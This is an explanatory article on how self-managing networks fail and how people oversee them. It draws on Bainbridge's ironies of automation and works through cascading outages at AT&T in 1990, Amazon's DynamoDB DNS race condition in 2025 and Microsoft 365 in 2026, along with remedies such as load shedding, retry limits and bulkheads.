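# Self-managing networks with little human supervision: how they fail and how people oversee them

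## What a self-managing network is and what oversight of it requires

A self-managing network is a distributed system (many machines working together over communication links) whose controllers configure, repair and adjust it without a person approving each action. Cloud platforms, mobile networks, power grids and fleets of driverless cars contain such controllers, many of which follow fixed rules that engineers wrote. People remain responsible for what the network does. Human oversight is their ability to see what it is doing, understand it, and stop or correct it in time.

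A load balancer is one of the simpler controllers. It spreads users' requests over a group of servers and sends each server a short test request, called a health check, every few seconds. When a server fails several checks in a row, the load balancer divides its share of requests among the others. This automatic transfer of work from a failed component to a working one is called failover. Once the server answers again, the load balancer resumes sending it requests. The repeated cycle of measuring a system, deciding on a change and applying it is called a control loop, and this one runs continuously without human supervision.

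Failover helps only if the machines that take over have spare capacity. In October 2013 a faulty hardware module in a Facebook data centre dropped traffic, and the network quickly shifted the load to other devices. The web and cache servers that received the surge ran out of processor capacity and failed 2.4% of requests. They recovered about five minutes after the fault began. Meza, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *A Large Scale Study of Data Center Network Reliability*, describe this as a typical mid-severity incident.

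Engineers also separate the data plane, which carries users' traffic, from the control plane, which decides how the network is configured. In a load balancer, the data plane forwards requests and the control plane decides which servers are in the pool. The distinction matters because a wrong decision in the control plane can reach every device that the controller programs, while a broken cable affects the traffic on that cable.

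### IBM's programme and the control cycle

In a keynote at Harvard in March 2001, Paul Horn, IBM's head of research, named the general idea autonomic computing, after the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heart rate and body temperature without conscious attention. IBM published a manifesto that October and reportedly distributed as many as 75,000 copies, according to the book chapter *Autonomic Attributes and the Grand Challenge* (2004). The manifesto was about complexity. Applications had grown to tens of millions of lines of code, and companies needed skilled staff to install, configure, tune and maintain them.

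*The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003), by two IBM researchers, brought the programme closer to a design. It described systems that manage themselves once administrators have given them high-level objectives, and listed four properties. Self-configuration means that components arrange themselves to deliver what administrators ask for. Self-optimisation means that the system continually tunes its parameters, of which a large database may have hundreds. Self-healing means that it detects, diagnoses and repairs local faults. Self-protection means that it defends itself as a whole against attacks and against cascading failures, in which each component's loss makes the loss of others more likely.

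Each building block in their design pairs a managed element, such as a server or a database, with an autonomic manager that controls it. The manager monitors the element and its surroundings, analyses the measurements, plans a change and executes it, and all four steps draw on a shared store of knowledge. The load balancer follows the same steps. It monitors servers through health checks, analyses the results by counting consecutive failures, plans a new division of work and executes the plan by changing the pool. Its knowledge is a list of servers and a few thresholds.

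Kephart and Chess gave a more elaborate example, a software upgrade. The system installs five new modules, and minutes later automatic tests find faulty output in three of them. The system immediately reverts to the old version. A diagnostic program then uses log files and a map of which modules depend on which to infer which of the three caused the problem, and sends a ticket to a software developer, who debugs the module. Even in this vision, the system relies on a person to fix faults it cannot fix itself.

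They expected people to hand over work in stages, first to systems that only collect information, then to systems that advise, and then to systems that make low-level decisions themselves (mobile operators now describe a similar progression with numbered levels of network autonomy). They wrote that automation would reduce the number of human errors but greatly magnify the consequences of any error people still made in setting its goals. Such an error would be hard to trace because a policy acts on the network indirectly. They did not think testing beforehand would resolve these risks, since engineers could hardly build a test system as large and complex as the real one. Controllers that adapt to one another can also become unstable even when nothing outside them changes.

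### What automation repairs and what still breaks

The article contained no measurements, but Facebook had some fifteen years later. In its older data centres, a person had to power-cycle a switch that stopped responding. This was slow, and in the meantime the remaining switches carried the extra traffic and became congested. Facebook's newer design puts the switches under central software that checks for a missed heartbeat (the regular signal by which a device shows that it is running) or an inconsistent setting. The software then restarts the affected interface or the whole device, or wipes and restores the device's storage. If the repair fails, the software opens a ticket for a person.

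Meza and colleagues report how this loop performed between 1 April and 1 May 2018. Rack switches connect the servers in one rack, fabric switches connect the racks, and core devices connect data centres to each other.

| Device | Share of faults fixed by software | Average wait | Average repair time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rack switches | 99.7% | 1 day | 2.91 seconds |
| Fabric switches | 99.5% | 3 days | 4.45 seconds |
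| Core devices | 75% | 4 minutes | 30.1 seconds |

The waits reflect priorities that engineers set, with core devices first. Core devices also have the lowest repair rate, because many of them run vendors' software that is incompatible with the repair system. Most of the repairs are simple. Half consist of turning a port off and on again, and another 32.4% restart a configuration service. The percentages probably overstate how much happened without people, because about 8.5% of the faults that the system "handled" were fan failures or devices that had stopped responding altogether. In those cases, the software gathered the details and passed the job to a technician. The figures also cover only one month at one company.

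Later accounts from the same company describe the same division of labour. Facebook (2020) explained that new hardware and software fail in new ways, so engineers must write new repair rules. Any failure the rules cannot fix still becomes a ticket for manual repair. In a talk, Meta (2022) presented another program, RepairBrain, which helps identify the physical repairs that might return a faulty machine to service sooner.

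The failures that automation misses differ from the ones it catches. Meza and colleagues also studied thousands of network incidents from 2011 to 2018 that disrupted Facebook's software. Maintenance caused 17% of them, hardware 13%, misconfiguration 13%, bugs 12% and accidents such as unplugging the wrong device 11%; engineers never determined the cause of 29%. At Microsoft's Azure cloud, hardware faults caused 32% of failures of individual switches, unplanned power loss 27% and bugs in the switch software 17%, according to the trade-press report *Microsoft does the math on Azure datacenter switch failures* (2021). The comparison is loose because the companies and counting methods differ, but it is consistent with the idea that spare devices and automatic repair handle broken hardware well and faulty changes badly.

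Google's records show a similar pattern. *Evolve or Die* (Govindan, Minei and colleagues, 2016) analysed all 103 post-mortem reports that Google's engineers had written on large network failures over two years. In nearly 70 of these failures, the part of the network that failed was undergoing a management operation, meaning planned work such as a software release, a router upgrade or the replacement of a component.

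One of these cases shows how routine work and automatic recovery can combine to cause an outage. A large Google border router had three redundant copies of its control software, which communicated over a separate control network. Staff took one router of that control network out of service to re-cable its power. A standby was meant to take over, but the failover timer was longer than the timeout after which the copies treated one another as failed. Two copies lost contact and each became master. A watchdog script meant for this situation resolved the conflict, but a bug left the surviving master with an inconsistent record of the switch ports. It programmed the switches wrongly, and the router dropped all its traffic. Failover then moved the attached clusters' traffic to Google's other backbone and overloaded it.

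Planned work did not necessarily cause all of the 70 failures, since Govindan and colleagues say that an operation in progress is not always the root cause. Some overlap is bound to occur by chance in a network where work never stops. Their reports also cover only failures of a kind not seen before, so nobody can use them to work out how risky an average operation is. *CAPA*, a newer Google draft by Liu, Scott and colleagues, written no earlier than 2022, attributes at least 58% of data-centre network outages since 2018 to management operations. It also reports that an average cluster network (the network of one data centre) undergoes a hardware repair every 35 minutes and an upgrade of its controller software every two weeks. People cannot approve every step by hand across a whole fleet of such networks, which is the practical case for automation. Operators cannot stop doing this work either,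 even though it is the main source of outages.

### Bainbridge's argument

If software fixes nearly everything, the people who remain are left with an arbitrary collection of duties. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), long before cloud computing, drawing on process plants and aircraft flight decks. She observed that designers automate because they consider the human operator unreliable, but then leave that same operator every task they could not work out how to automate. The operator's two main duties are to watch the automatic system and to take over when it fails.

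Taking over requires skill, which decays without use. An experienced plant operator changes a process with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and sets it oscillating. After a long spell of monitoring, an experienced operator may control the process no better than an inexperienced one. People also recall knowledge more slowly when they seldom use it. An operator in active control has a mental picture of the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come to the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build up this picture. Someone called in by an alarm has not had that time, and must take over when the process is behaving abnormally and requires more skill than usual.

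People also struggle to monitor automated systems. Laboratory studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms can alert operators to problems, but someone must then notice when the alarms fail. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it, so that no trend appears until the system is beyond control. If designers installed the computer because it can decide faster and use more variables than a person, an operator cannot check its decisions as they happen. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, in which people rarely need to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

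The vigilance findings carry over least to networks, because network engineers rely on alarms rather than watching a dial. The points about practice and about the current picture seem to apply in a network control room just as they do in a chemical plant, and the worry about lost skill has returned for people who supervise AI agents. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, used case studies from three technology-dependent domains to identify where the ironies persist. Nash (2024), in *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, provides a rough figure for software operations. A keyword search of more than 10,000 incident reports led to 189 in which automation played a part, and people had to intervene in 75% of them. This figure is a poor guide to how often automation needs help in general, since a fault that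 software repairs quietly seldom leads to a report. It does suggest that people usually have to step in to resolve incidents serious enough to write up.

Bainbridge recommended that operators regularly control the system by hand or, failing that, train on simulators. Google's periodic rehearsals of disaster scenarios, which Govindan and colleagues mention, are a close equivalent of simulator training. Bainbridge also noted that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training has to teach general problem-solving strategies.

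### Four abilities

To oversee a self-managing network, people must be able to see what it is doing, understand it, reach the system, and act in time. A network can remove any one of these abilities without affecting the others.

To see what has gone wrong, operators need monitoring that keeps working during the failure. In another of Google's cases, operators steered traffic away from a link to test it for errors, but the setting they chose still let some live traffic through. The tests disrupted that traffic, and switches lost contact with their controller. The switches tried to fail over to another controller, but this required a lookup that crossed the same bad link. The attempts piled up until they reached an operating system limit, and the cluster's entire control plane failed. Operators took a long time to find the cause because both sets of monitoring collectors were inside the failed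 cluster.

A person may have a full set of graphs and still not understand them. During the migration of some links on one Google backbone, two records of the network's layout briefly disagreed, and a bug led one program to list the same addresses under more than one cluster. A second program, designed on the assumption that each address belongs to only one cluster, treated the backbone as failed and moved the traffic of several metropolitan areas to the other backbone, which overloaded. An engineer who sees that overload has to trace it back through two programs to a change on the first backbone. Undoing the last change does not always fix the problem. When a software upgrade led to a data-centre outage at Facebook in January 2012, engineers immediately began to restore the old version, but the load stayed unbalanced until one of them reset the load balancer by hand.

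Reaching the system means having a working path to the equipment and the credentials and tools to change it. Engineers normally repair a network through that same network, so the usual safeguard is out-of-band access, a route to the equipment that does not depend on the network under repair. This safeguard can also fail. Three of the failures in Google's post-mortems were caused by the complete loss of such a separate control network. Liu and colleagues also warn of circular dependencies, such as a network that needs a storage service to start when the storage service itself needs the network.

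Time is the hardest of the four to provide. About 80% of the failures that Govindan and colleagues studied lasted between 10 and 100 minutes, while the target for the most important traffic was a few minutes of downtime per month. Liu and colleagues estimate that one of Google's cloud zones can be down for about four minutes a month, so almost any failure that requires a person to intervene breaks the target. Bainbridge had argued that whether a person can handle a failure depends on the speed of the process. If the process can safely run for several minutes while an operator works out what is happening, a person can shut it down. If less time is available, thoroughly practised responses may save some. Failures that unfold within seconds require a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, they should not build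 the process.

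## How automatic recovery spread failures at AT&T in 1990 and Microsoft in 2026

Automatic recovery can spread a fault from machine to machine if a recovering machine puts extra strain on neighbours that share its weakness. This happened in AT&T's long-distance telephone network in January 1990 and in Microsoft's email service in November 2026. By contrast, when a faulty module pushed traffic onto other Facebook servers in October 2013, those servers recovered in about five minutes.

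### AT&T, 15 January 1990

AT&T carried its long-distance calls through 114 computers called switches, which set up each call by exchanging short messages over a separate signalling network. Each switch kept a table of which other switches were in service. A switch that detected an internal problem notified the others, stopped taking calls for a few seconds while it reset itself, and then resumed taking calls. In December 1989 AT&T installed software meant to speed up this recovery. Previously, a recovered switch sent a special message signalling that it was back in service. With the new software, the other switches marked it as in service as soon as they received a call message from it.

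The update contained a programming error, which Dennis Burke (1995) traces in *All Circuits are Busy Now*. At about 2:25 p.m. on Monday 15 January, a switch in New York reset itself. When it came back, it began sending out the calls that had built up. A neighbouring switch received the first message and started to update its table. A second message arrived less than ten milliseconds later, before the neighbour had finished. The program should have processed the second message normally, but a misplaced "break", an instruction that makes a C program leave the block it is in, made it skip that step. The program went on without the settings the step would have prepared and overwrote data that the switch needed for communication.

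Error-checking software found the damaged data and reset the switch, as designed. A backup processor took over, but another pair of closely spaced messages caused the same error there. When the switch came back, it too had a backlog to send, and its messages reset other switches. All 114 switches ran the same program, so a switch that had just recovered could fail again as soon as one of its neighbours came back.

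The network stayed in this condition for nine hours, and about half of the calls placed through AT&T failed. Burke says more than 50 million calls were blocked, while Bruce Sterling gives a figure of about 70 million in *The Hacker Crackdown* (1992). People who hear a busy signal tend to redial, so the total depends on how repeated attempts are counted.

AT&T's engineers stabilised the network by suspending some signalling traffic, which reduced the number of messages reaching each switch. By 11:30 p.m. call volumes had also fallen, and the resets stopped. The engineers then restored the previous version of the software. A rough calculation shows why a lower load helped even while the error was still in place. If a recovering switch sends a neighbour 100 call messages a second at random moments, the chance that the second message arrives within ten milliseconds of the first is about 63%.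 At ten messages a second the chance is about 10%, so most recoveries would no longer cause another failure.

### Microsoft 365, 12 and 13 November 2026

Outlook users reach Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, through a fleet of servers that Microsoft calls a networking gateway. In July 2026 Microsoft began installing a fix written only for these servers, releasing it in stages over several weeks. The gateway ran normally for more than three months. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), published on 20 November, traces the outage to a latent defect that is absent from standard Windows installations.

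The defect involved locks, which let only one thread (one running strand of a program) use a piece of shared data at a time while other threads that need it wait. Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive who published a summary of the findings, called the problem "lock contention", according to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). Under certain traffic, too many threads in the process that handles incoming connections waited for the same lock. Requests piled up until they exhausted the server's processor time and memory, and the server stopped responding.

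Microsoft's load tests missed the defect because they used a different mix of traffic and mostly older machines with fewer processor cores. Newer machines were more vulnerable to the defect because their extra cores let more threads run at once and compete for the lock. Testing on weaker hardware is normally the cautious choice because it should run out of capacity first. The staged rollout could reveal only faults that appeared under the conditions of those weeks, so it spread the defect to gateway servers all over the world.

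Three further conditions coincided on 12 November. Microsoft runs two gateway systems of different design so that services can move from one to the other. At 01:07 UTC, a routing problem in the eastern United States caused timeouts in Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, and Teams automatically switched to the gateway that Exchange Online was using. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* gives this sequence and adds that nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service at the time. Lamanna had first attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated issue from the day before, but Microsoft's final report attributed it to planned maintenance, during which the company was installing a new version of the service. The third condition was the daily peak in North American traffic, and users began to lose access at 16:20 UTC, late morning in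 New York.

Microsoft considers this combination to be within normal operating limits, and its services had faced similar conditions earlier that year. In January, maintenance on some North American infrastructure reduced capacity and overloaded a service, according to a Microsoft notice that Excel Micro (2026) reposted. On 1 June, a configuration change forced a failover in a sign-in service just as European traffic was rising. The service ran short of processor time and memory for four hours, according to Microsoft's notice *MO1329260* (2026). Neither notice mentions the July defect, but the incidents suggest that a failover during a busy period with reduced capacity is an ordinary event that engineers have to plan for.

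When servers stopped responding in November, the traffic management system sent their requests to servers that still worked. Because of the defect, the extra load made those servers more likely to hang as well. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. Lamanna gave this figure for the whole gateway, but El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) applies it to servers in North America, so the worldwide share may have been lower.

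Microsoft had tried to prevent such a spread by dividing the gateway's servers into thousands of capacity units, grouped by region, as Mynavi News' *Microsoft 365障害、ゲートウェイの80%以上が応答不能に 世界規模に拡大した原因とは* (2026) describes. Engineers call these partitions bulkheads, after the walls that keep a leak in one compartment from sinking a ship. Lamanna said that a separate issue had stopped the bulkheads from working, but the preliminary report did not explain that issue, as Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) points out. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026), which draws on the final report, says the system redistributed traffic to healthy servers worldwide. If so, the failover traffic probably crossed the boundaries that the bulkheads were supposed to enforce.

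The failure spread faster than engineers could diagnose it. They did not establish until 19:20 UTC, three hours after the outage began, that the problem was the number of missing servers and not a surge in traffic. By then most of the damage had happened. An executive's internal memo described the response as a "fog of war", in which engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages across 11 chats and diagnostic data was scattered over several tracking systems. The engineers had plenty of data but no shared record of which explanations they had considered and what they had decided. An early public statement, which IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) quotes, attributed the outage to a network capacity upgrade and a recent network change. Microsoft's later accounts attributed it to the July defect instead.

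Microsoft ruled out a cyberattack and AI as causes in both its early statement and its final report. This is the company's finding about its own systems, but fixed rules for moving traffic and one faulty change are enough to explain what happened.

The main impact of the outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes. In Britain, the outage affected hundreds of hospitals, surgeries and community services, and some hospitals cancelled operations. It also weakened some of the tools people use to supervise email. IT之家's *微软公布 Outlook 全球宕机最终报告* (2026) reports that the function that deletes malicious messages after delivery ran late because it could not fetch new threat information. Security administrators also had difficulty deleting quarantined messages and changing their blocked-sender lists.

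### How ordinary conditions add up to a collapse

An invented example shows why conditions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. One hundred servers share their work evenly, and each hangs if its load goes above 100 units. Their combined load is normally 8,000 units, or 80 per server.

| Total load | Servers working | Load per server |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100 | 80 |
| 8,000 | 86 | 93 |
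| 8,800 | 100 | 88 |
| 8,800 | 86 | 102 |

The servers stay below the limit if 14 of them are taken out of service, or if traffic rises by 10%. An engineer who tested each change separately would approve both, but together they put every remaining server slightly over the limit. Loads are never perfectly even, so a few servers hang first. If five hang and the load balancer moves their share to the others, the remaining 81 carry 109 units each. After ten more hang, 71 carry 124 each. Each failure increases the overload, so later servers hang faster.

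The example also shows how small the difference can be between a normal day and an outage. Two more working servers, for a total of 88, would have put this imaginary fleet exactly at its limit of 100 units per server, and three more would have kept it running. An hour earlier, when each server was handling 93 units, an observer would have seen no errors.

Once the servers have hung, removing the extra traffic and restarting them may not be enough, because an email program or a phone that receives no answer usually sends its request again. Users' normal requests add up to 8,000 units, or 80 for each of the 100 servers. If engineers restart all the servers at the same moment and every failed request is followed by one retry, the servers receive 16,000 units, or 160 each, and hang again. The new failures produce new retries, so the load stays at 16,000 although users are asking for no more than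 they did before the outage.

Before the failure, the servers could handle a demand of almost 10,000 units, but now they can recover only if demand falls below 5,000, because 5,000 requests and 5,000 retries add up to their full capacity of 10,000. With three retries for each request, demand has to fall below 2,500. In general, if the servers can carry C units and each failed request leads to r retries, demand has to fall below C / (1 + r).

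Restarting the servers one at a time makes matters worse. The first server to return receives the demand that 100 servers used to share, plus the retries, and hangs almost immediately. Microsoft had this problem on 12 November. According to Mint's *Microsoft explains global outage* (2026), the company's automated restoration system was not designed for a failure of this size, and accumulated requests hit each server as soon as it came back.

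Microsoft's engineers eventually wrote an update that returned the connection-handling code to its earlier state. They could not undo the latest release, because the faulty change was months old and their usual rollback tools could not remove it quickly. They had to take each server out of service, restart it, install the update, restart it again and return it to the pool. They began at 07:20 UTC on 13 November and updated servers in large groups, sometimes more than half of a region at a time, so that the returning servers could share the waiting traffic. They started with Asia-Pacific and then Europe, and the main impact ended at 16:10 UTC. Microsoft closed the incident at 04:15 UTC on 14 November, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026).

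### Metastable failures

Operators had long been familiar with overloads that keep themselves going. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) gave them a common description in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*, which drew on failures at Facebook. A metastable failure begins with a trigger, such as a burst of traffic or the loss of some servers, and a sustaining effect keeps the system overloaded after the trigger has gone. In the example above, more traffic and fewer servers together are the trigger, and the retries are the sustaining effect.

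They distinguish three states. A stable system recovers from a disturbance without help, as the imaginary fleet would at 4,000 units. A vulnerable system, such as the fleet at 8,000 units, works well, but a large enough trigger can push it into the metastable state. There it is busy but completes little useful work until someone makes a strong enough correction.

Operators often run systems in the vulnerable state on purpose. Keeping the fleet below 5,000 units would leave half of it idle on an ordinary day. Bronson and colleagues also observe that the sustaining effect often comes from a feature that makes the system faster or more reliable in normal times, such as retries or failover. They regard the sustaining effect as the root cause, because any of several triggers could have started the same failure. If engineers fix only the trigger after an outage, the system remains just as vulnerable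 to the next trigger.

For *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched public incident reports for such failures outside Facebook. They found 22 cases at 11 organisations, with outages lasting from 1.5 to about 73 hours. At least four of fifteen major outages at Amazon's cloud over a decade were metastable. Engineers' mistakes and dormant bugs accounted for about 45% of the triggers, and load spikes appeared in about 35% of the cases. Retries helped to sustain more than half of the failures. The sample includes only outages serious enough for a company to explain in public, and the researchers had to infer the mechanism from what each company chose to write. The cases show that the pattern recurs in many kinds of system, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is.

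They also found that a sustaining effect can reduce capacity instead of adding load. In a case at Twitter, long request queues filled the servers' memory. The servers then spent more time clearing unused data, which slowed them down and made the queues longer. A cache, a fast store of recent answers, can cause a similar problem. If the cache normally answers 90% of requests, the database behind it receives only 10%. When engineers restart the cache and it is empty, the database receives ten times its usual load. If the database then answers too late for the program to store the results, the cache never refills.

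Both outages fit the description, with some differences. At AT&T, a reset in New York triggered the failure, and the messages that followed each reset sustained it. Lower call volumes and fewer signalling messages ended it. Microsoft's service was still down at 07:20 UTC (2:20 a.m. in New York), when the peak in North American traffic had certainly passed. Waiting requests kept knocking out servers that engineers had restarted, but the defective code was also still in place, and it lowered the load at which a server would hang. Microsoft reduced the traffic and replaced the code together, so the public accounts do not show whether a sharp reduction in traffic alone would have restored the service. Amazon's server-lease manager also collapsed in October 2025 and could not work through its backlog.

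*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) presents a method to help find vulnerable designs before they fail. It models a server, its queue and its retries as a Markov chain, a mathematical model that moves between states with fixed probabilities, and uses the chain to estimate how long the system would take to recover from overload. The recovery time rises steeply as settings such as the timeout or the number of retries approach a metastable region. The calculation is quick enough for engineers to compare many settings. However, they have to supply the server's real capacity, which limits the method in a case like Microsoft's, where load tests had given the wrong impression of that capacity.

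### Load shedding, retry limits and bulkheads

Load shedding means rejecting some requests so that a server can finish the others. In the invented example, suppose each of the 86 working servers accepts at most 90 units and rejects the rest. The servers then handle 7,740 of the 8,800 units. About 12% of users get an error, but the servers keep running. Without shedding, everyone would eventually get an error. Engineers used some form of load shedding to end more than 55% of the failures that Huang and colleagues studied, and AT&T achieved the same effect by suspending signalling traffic.

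Rejecting a request must take the servers very little work. If each rejected user tries once more, the servers have to turn away about 35% of everything that arrives to serve the same 7,740 units. A server that does half the work of handling a request before rejecting it can still hang. At Microsoft, the defect was in the process that handles incoming connections, so a gateway that had to accept a connection before rejecting it might have run into the same lock.

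Load shedding also requires knowing how much load a system can handle. Microsoft's engineers would have had to set the threshold from load tests, which had mostly run on machines that did not show the problem. A controller that measures delays and queue lengths while the system runs can partly avoid this difficulty. Uber reports that replacing fixed limits on its databases with an adaptive load manager reduced P99 latency, the response time that 99% of requests stay within, by about 70%. That figure covers day-to-day performance and does not show how the load manager would behave in a cascading failure.

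Another way to shed load is to stop removing servers once more than a set share of them has failed the health check, as some load balancers do. In the example, with 14 servers down and a load of 8,800, such a load balancer would keep sending each broken server its usual 88 units. Those requests, 14% of the total, would fail, but the other 86 servers would also stay at 88 units each and survive, so the failure would not spread. The rule has to be in place beforehand, because a cascade can become unrecoverable before anyone has agreed on a diagnosis, as it did on 12 November.

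Retry limits reduce the extra traffic that sustains an overload. For example, a program's retries might be capped at 10% of its normal requests. The imaginary fleet at 8,000 units would then receive at most 8,800, which 100 servers can carry, so it would recover without a large drop in demand. With 14 servers missing, 8,800 units would still be too much, at 102 per server. A fleet with a retry limit therefore needs less spare capacity, but it still needs some. Limits are also hard to enforce when requests pass through several programs. If three programs in a row each make up to four attempts, a single click can produce 64 requests at the last one.

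Retrying is still often useful. During the outage, Microsoft extended how long Exchange Online kept trying to deliver a message from 24 to 48 hours, and it found no permanently lost business email. Some senders did receive failure notices for messages to personal mailboxes that had been inactive for more than 30 days. Email can wait for hours, so its retries can be far apart. A person trying to open a mailbox will not wait that long, so limits on retries suit some traffic better than others.

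Bulkheads limit how far a failure spreads. If engineers split the imaginary fleet into ten pools of ten servers, each with its own tenth of the users, a collapse in one pool affects 10% of users. But pools cannot share spare capacity, so each needs more of it than a tenth of a single shared fleet would. If three servers in one pool broke, the other seven would have to carry 800 units, or 114 each, and the pool would hang. In a shared fleet, the same three failures would raise each server's load only from 80 to 82 units.

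Bulkheads conflict with failover. Sending users from a pool in trouble to another pool helps them immediately, but it can also spread the trouble to that pool. Engineers have to decide in advance how much traffic may cross a bulkhead and test that the limit holds under load. Bulkheads also offer little protection if the same conditions occur in every pool at once. If the missing servers and the extra traffic were spread evenly over all ten pools, every pool would be over its limit. At Microsoft, the peak and the routing problem were both in North America, so working bulkheads would probably have spared most other regions.

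Differences between systems helped more during the Microsoft outage. Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive could move to the other gateway, which Microsoft had built differently, and recovered sooner. Teams chats and meetings worked for most of the outage. Exchange Online could not move "for scale reasons", according to Microsoft's preliminary report. AT&T had no second type of switch to fall back on. It is expensive to keep a second system of a different design with enough capacity for all the traffic.

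Microsoft's planned repairs include most of these remedies. It intends to keep Teams failovers within the affected region by the end of 2026, and to divide gateway capacity into separate pools for different services by the end of March 2027. It is also extending its load tests to the newest many-core servers and adding protection for servers that have just restarted. According to internal memos, it plans to add load shedding too. These repairs should make a cascade smaller and shorter, but another defect could still appear under conditions that nobody thought to test. Windows Central's conclusion that similar outages should not happen again if Microsoft completes this work therefore seems too hopeful.

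One of the new goals may work against the others. Jason Henderson, who heads the core Microsoft 365 engineering group, wants urgent security fixes safely deployed worldwide within an hour of detection. In a separate incident, an urgent fix had taken five to six days to reach every server. The July defect arrived in a fix, and several weeks of gradual release did not reveal it. A one-hour release would leave far less time to notice a fault before it reached every server, so working bulkheads and a quick way to reverse changes would become more important.

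## How Amazon's automation deleted its own address records in 2025

At AT&T and Microsoft, traffic from failed or recovering machines brought down working ones. Amazon's outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 began instead when a clean-up program deleted the network addresses of a healthy database, and the programs that normally keep those addresses up to date could not put them back. Gergely's *What caused the large AWS outage?* reports that Signal stopped working, Slack and Zoom had problems, and British taxpayers could not reach the tax authority's website. Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but by then other automatic systems had fallen behind, and customers had trouble until the following afternoon.

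The fullest account of the chain of events is *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Craig Howard, who works on the DynamoDB database, later explained the first fault in more detail at AWS's re:Invent conference, and Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025* has a machine-made transcript of his talk. All times here are Pacific, three hours behind Northern Virginia.

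### DNS, plans and Enactors

The database, DynamoDB, stores data for AWS's customers and for many other AWS services. Programs connect to it using a fixed name, which the Domain Name System (DNS) translates into a numerical IP address. A program queries a resolver, a server that temporarily stores recent answers. If the resolver has no stored answer, it queries the authoritative server, which holds the official record. If that record is empty, the reply contains neither an address nor an error message, so the program cannot connect even though the database is running.

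DynamoDB is too large for a single address. In each region (a group of data centres in one part of the world), it has hundreds of load balancers with hundreds of servers behind each. Services of this size maintain hundreds of thousands of DNS records. AWS changes the records when it adds servers, replaces hardware or moves traffic away from partly failing equipment.

Two programs make these changes. The DNS Planner monitors the health and capacity of the load balancers and periodically writes a plan, a text file that lists the load balancers and the share of traffic for each. The DNS Enactor carries out the plan by changing the records in Route 53, AWS's DNS service. The Planner needs information from several other services, but if one of them fails, it writes no new plan and the existing addresses stay in place. The Enactor depends on as few services as possible, because AWS expected to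 need it during its worst outages. Three Enactors run in each region, in separate availability zones (groups of data centres that should keep running if another group fails). They all do the same work, so if one fails, the others can continue.

An Enactor builds a new set of records for each plan. It then redirects the name that customers use from the old set to the new one, and engineers can undo a bad plan by pointing the name back. Before changing a name, an Enactor takes a lock, which is a small DNS record that identifies the holder. If the lock is taken, the Enactor waits and tries again. Other AWS teams keep such locks in DynamoDB, but DynamoDB's recovery could not depend on DynamoDB itself. DynamoDB has several names, for example for different versions of the internet protocol, and each has its own lock, so an Enactor has to take one lock after another to apply a single plan.

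### The race between the Enactors

A race condition is a fault that appears only when concurrent steps happen in a particular order. One emptied DynamoDB's main record at 11:48 PM on 19 October. The order of its steps is easiest to follow with the plan numbers Howard made up for his talk.

| Step | Delayed Enactor | Fast Enactor | Plan behind the main name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirms that plan 110 is newer than the plan in use and starts applying it | | An earlier plan |
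| 2 | Repeatedly fails to obtain a lock | Applies newer plans, up to 145 | 145 |
| 3 | Obtains the lock and applies plan 110 | Starts deleting old plans | 110 |
| 4 | | Deletes plan 110 because it is much older than 145 | None |

The check in step 1 was correct when the Enactor made it, but the Enactor made it only once, before starting on the list of names, and by step 3 the result was out of date. The lock did not help because it only stops two Enactors from changing the same name at once, and the delayed Enactor had waited its turn. A second check just before the change would have caught the old plan, if the check and the change formed one indivisible step.

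AWS's engineers had expected an Enactor to bring back a slightly older plan now and then. Such a plan still works, and a newer one soon replaces it. They had not expected an Enactor to bring back a plan old enough for the clean-up to delete. The clean-up removes old plans because every plan adds a complete set of records, and AWS worried about reaching Route 53's record limit. It chose which plans to delete by age, which was safe as long as no very old plan was in use.

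Soon after the outage, Gergely asked why one Enactor had been so slow, since AWS's summary mentioned only "unusually high delays". Howard explained that the Enactor had failed to get the lock several times in a row, waiting after each attempt. If three Enactors had equal chances of getting each lock, a given one would have about a 1.7% chance of failing ten times in a row. The real odds are not public, and Howard called the sequence very unusual. But AWS had used this locking method for years, with an identical system in every region, so even a much rarer sequence was likely to happen eventually.

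The summary describes two Enactors, while Howard described three. In his account, one had finished plan 145 and was cleaning up, another was about to install plan 146, and the third was delayed. The accounts are compatible because the deletion required only the delayed Enactor and the one cleaning up. The Enactor with plan 146 should have filled the empty record almost at once, and Howard thought the service would then have recovered very quickly.

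A safety feature stopped the Enactors from applying any later plan. To make a bad plan easy to undo, every change to the main name also updated a rollback record to point to the plan that had just been in use. The two updates formed a single transaction, so either both took effect or neither did. Once the clean-up had deleted the plan in use, the rollback record had nothing to point to, and the software could not handle this case.

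Computer Enhance's *DynamoDB, Don't Leave Me Hanging!* objects that neither the summary nor the talk explains this last bug. A straightforward program would copy the old name into the rollback record, whether or not anything still existed under that name. The objection seems fair, because the public accounts explain how the record became empty much better than why it stayed empty, even though the second fault turned a brief interruption into a long one.

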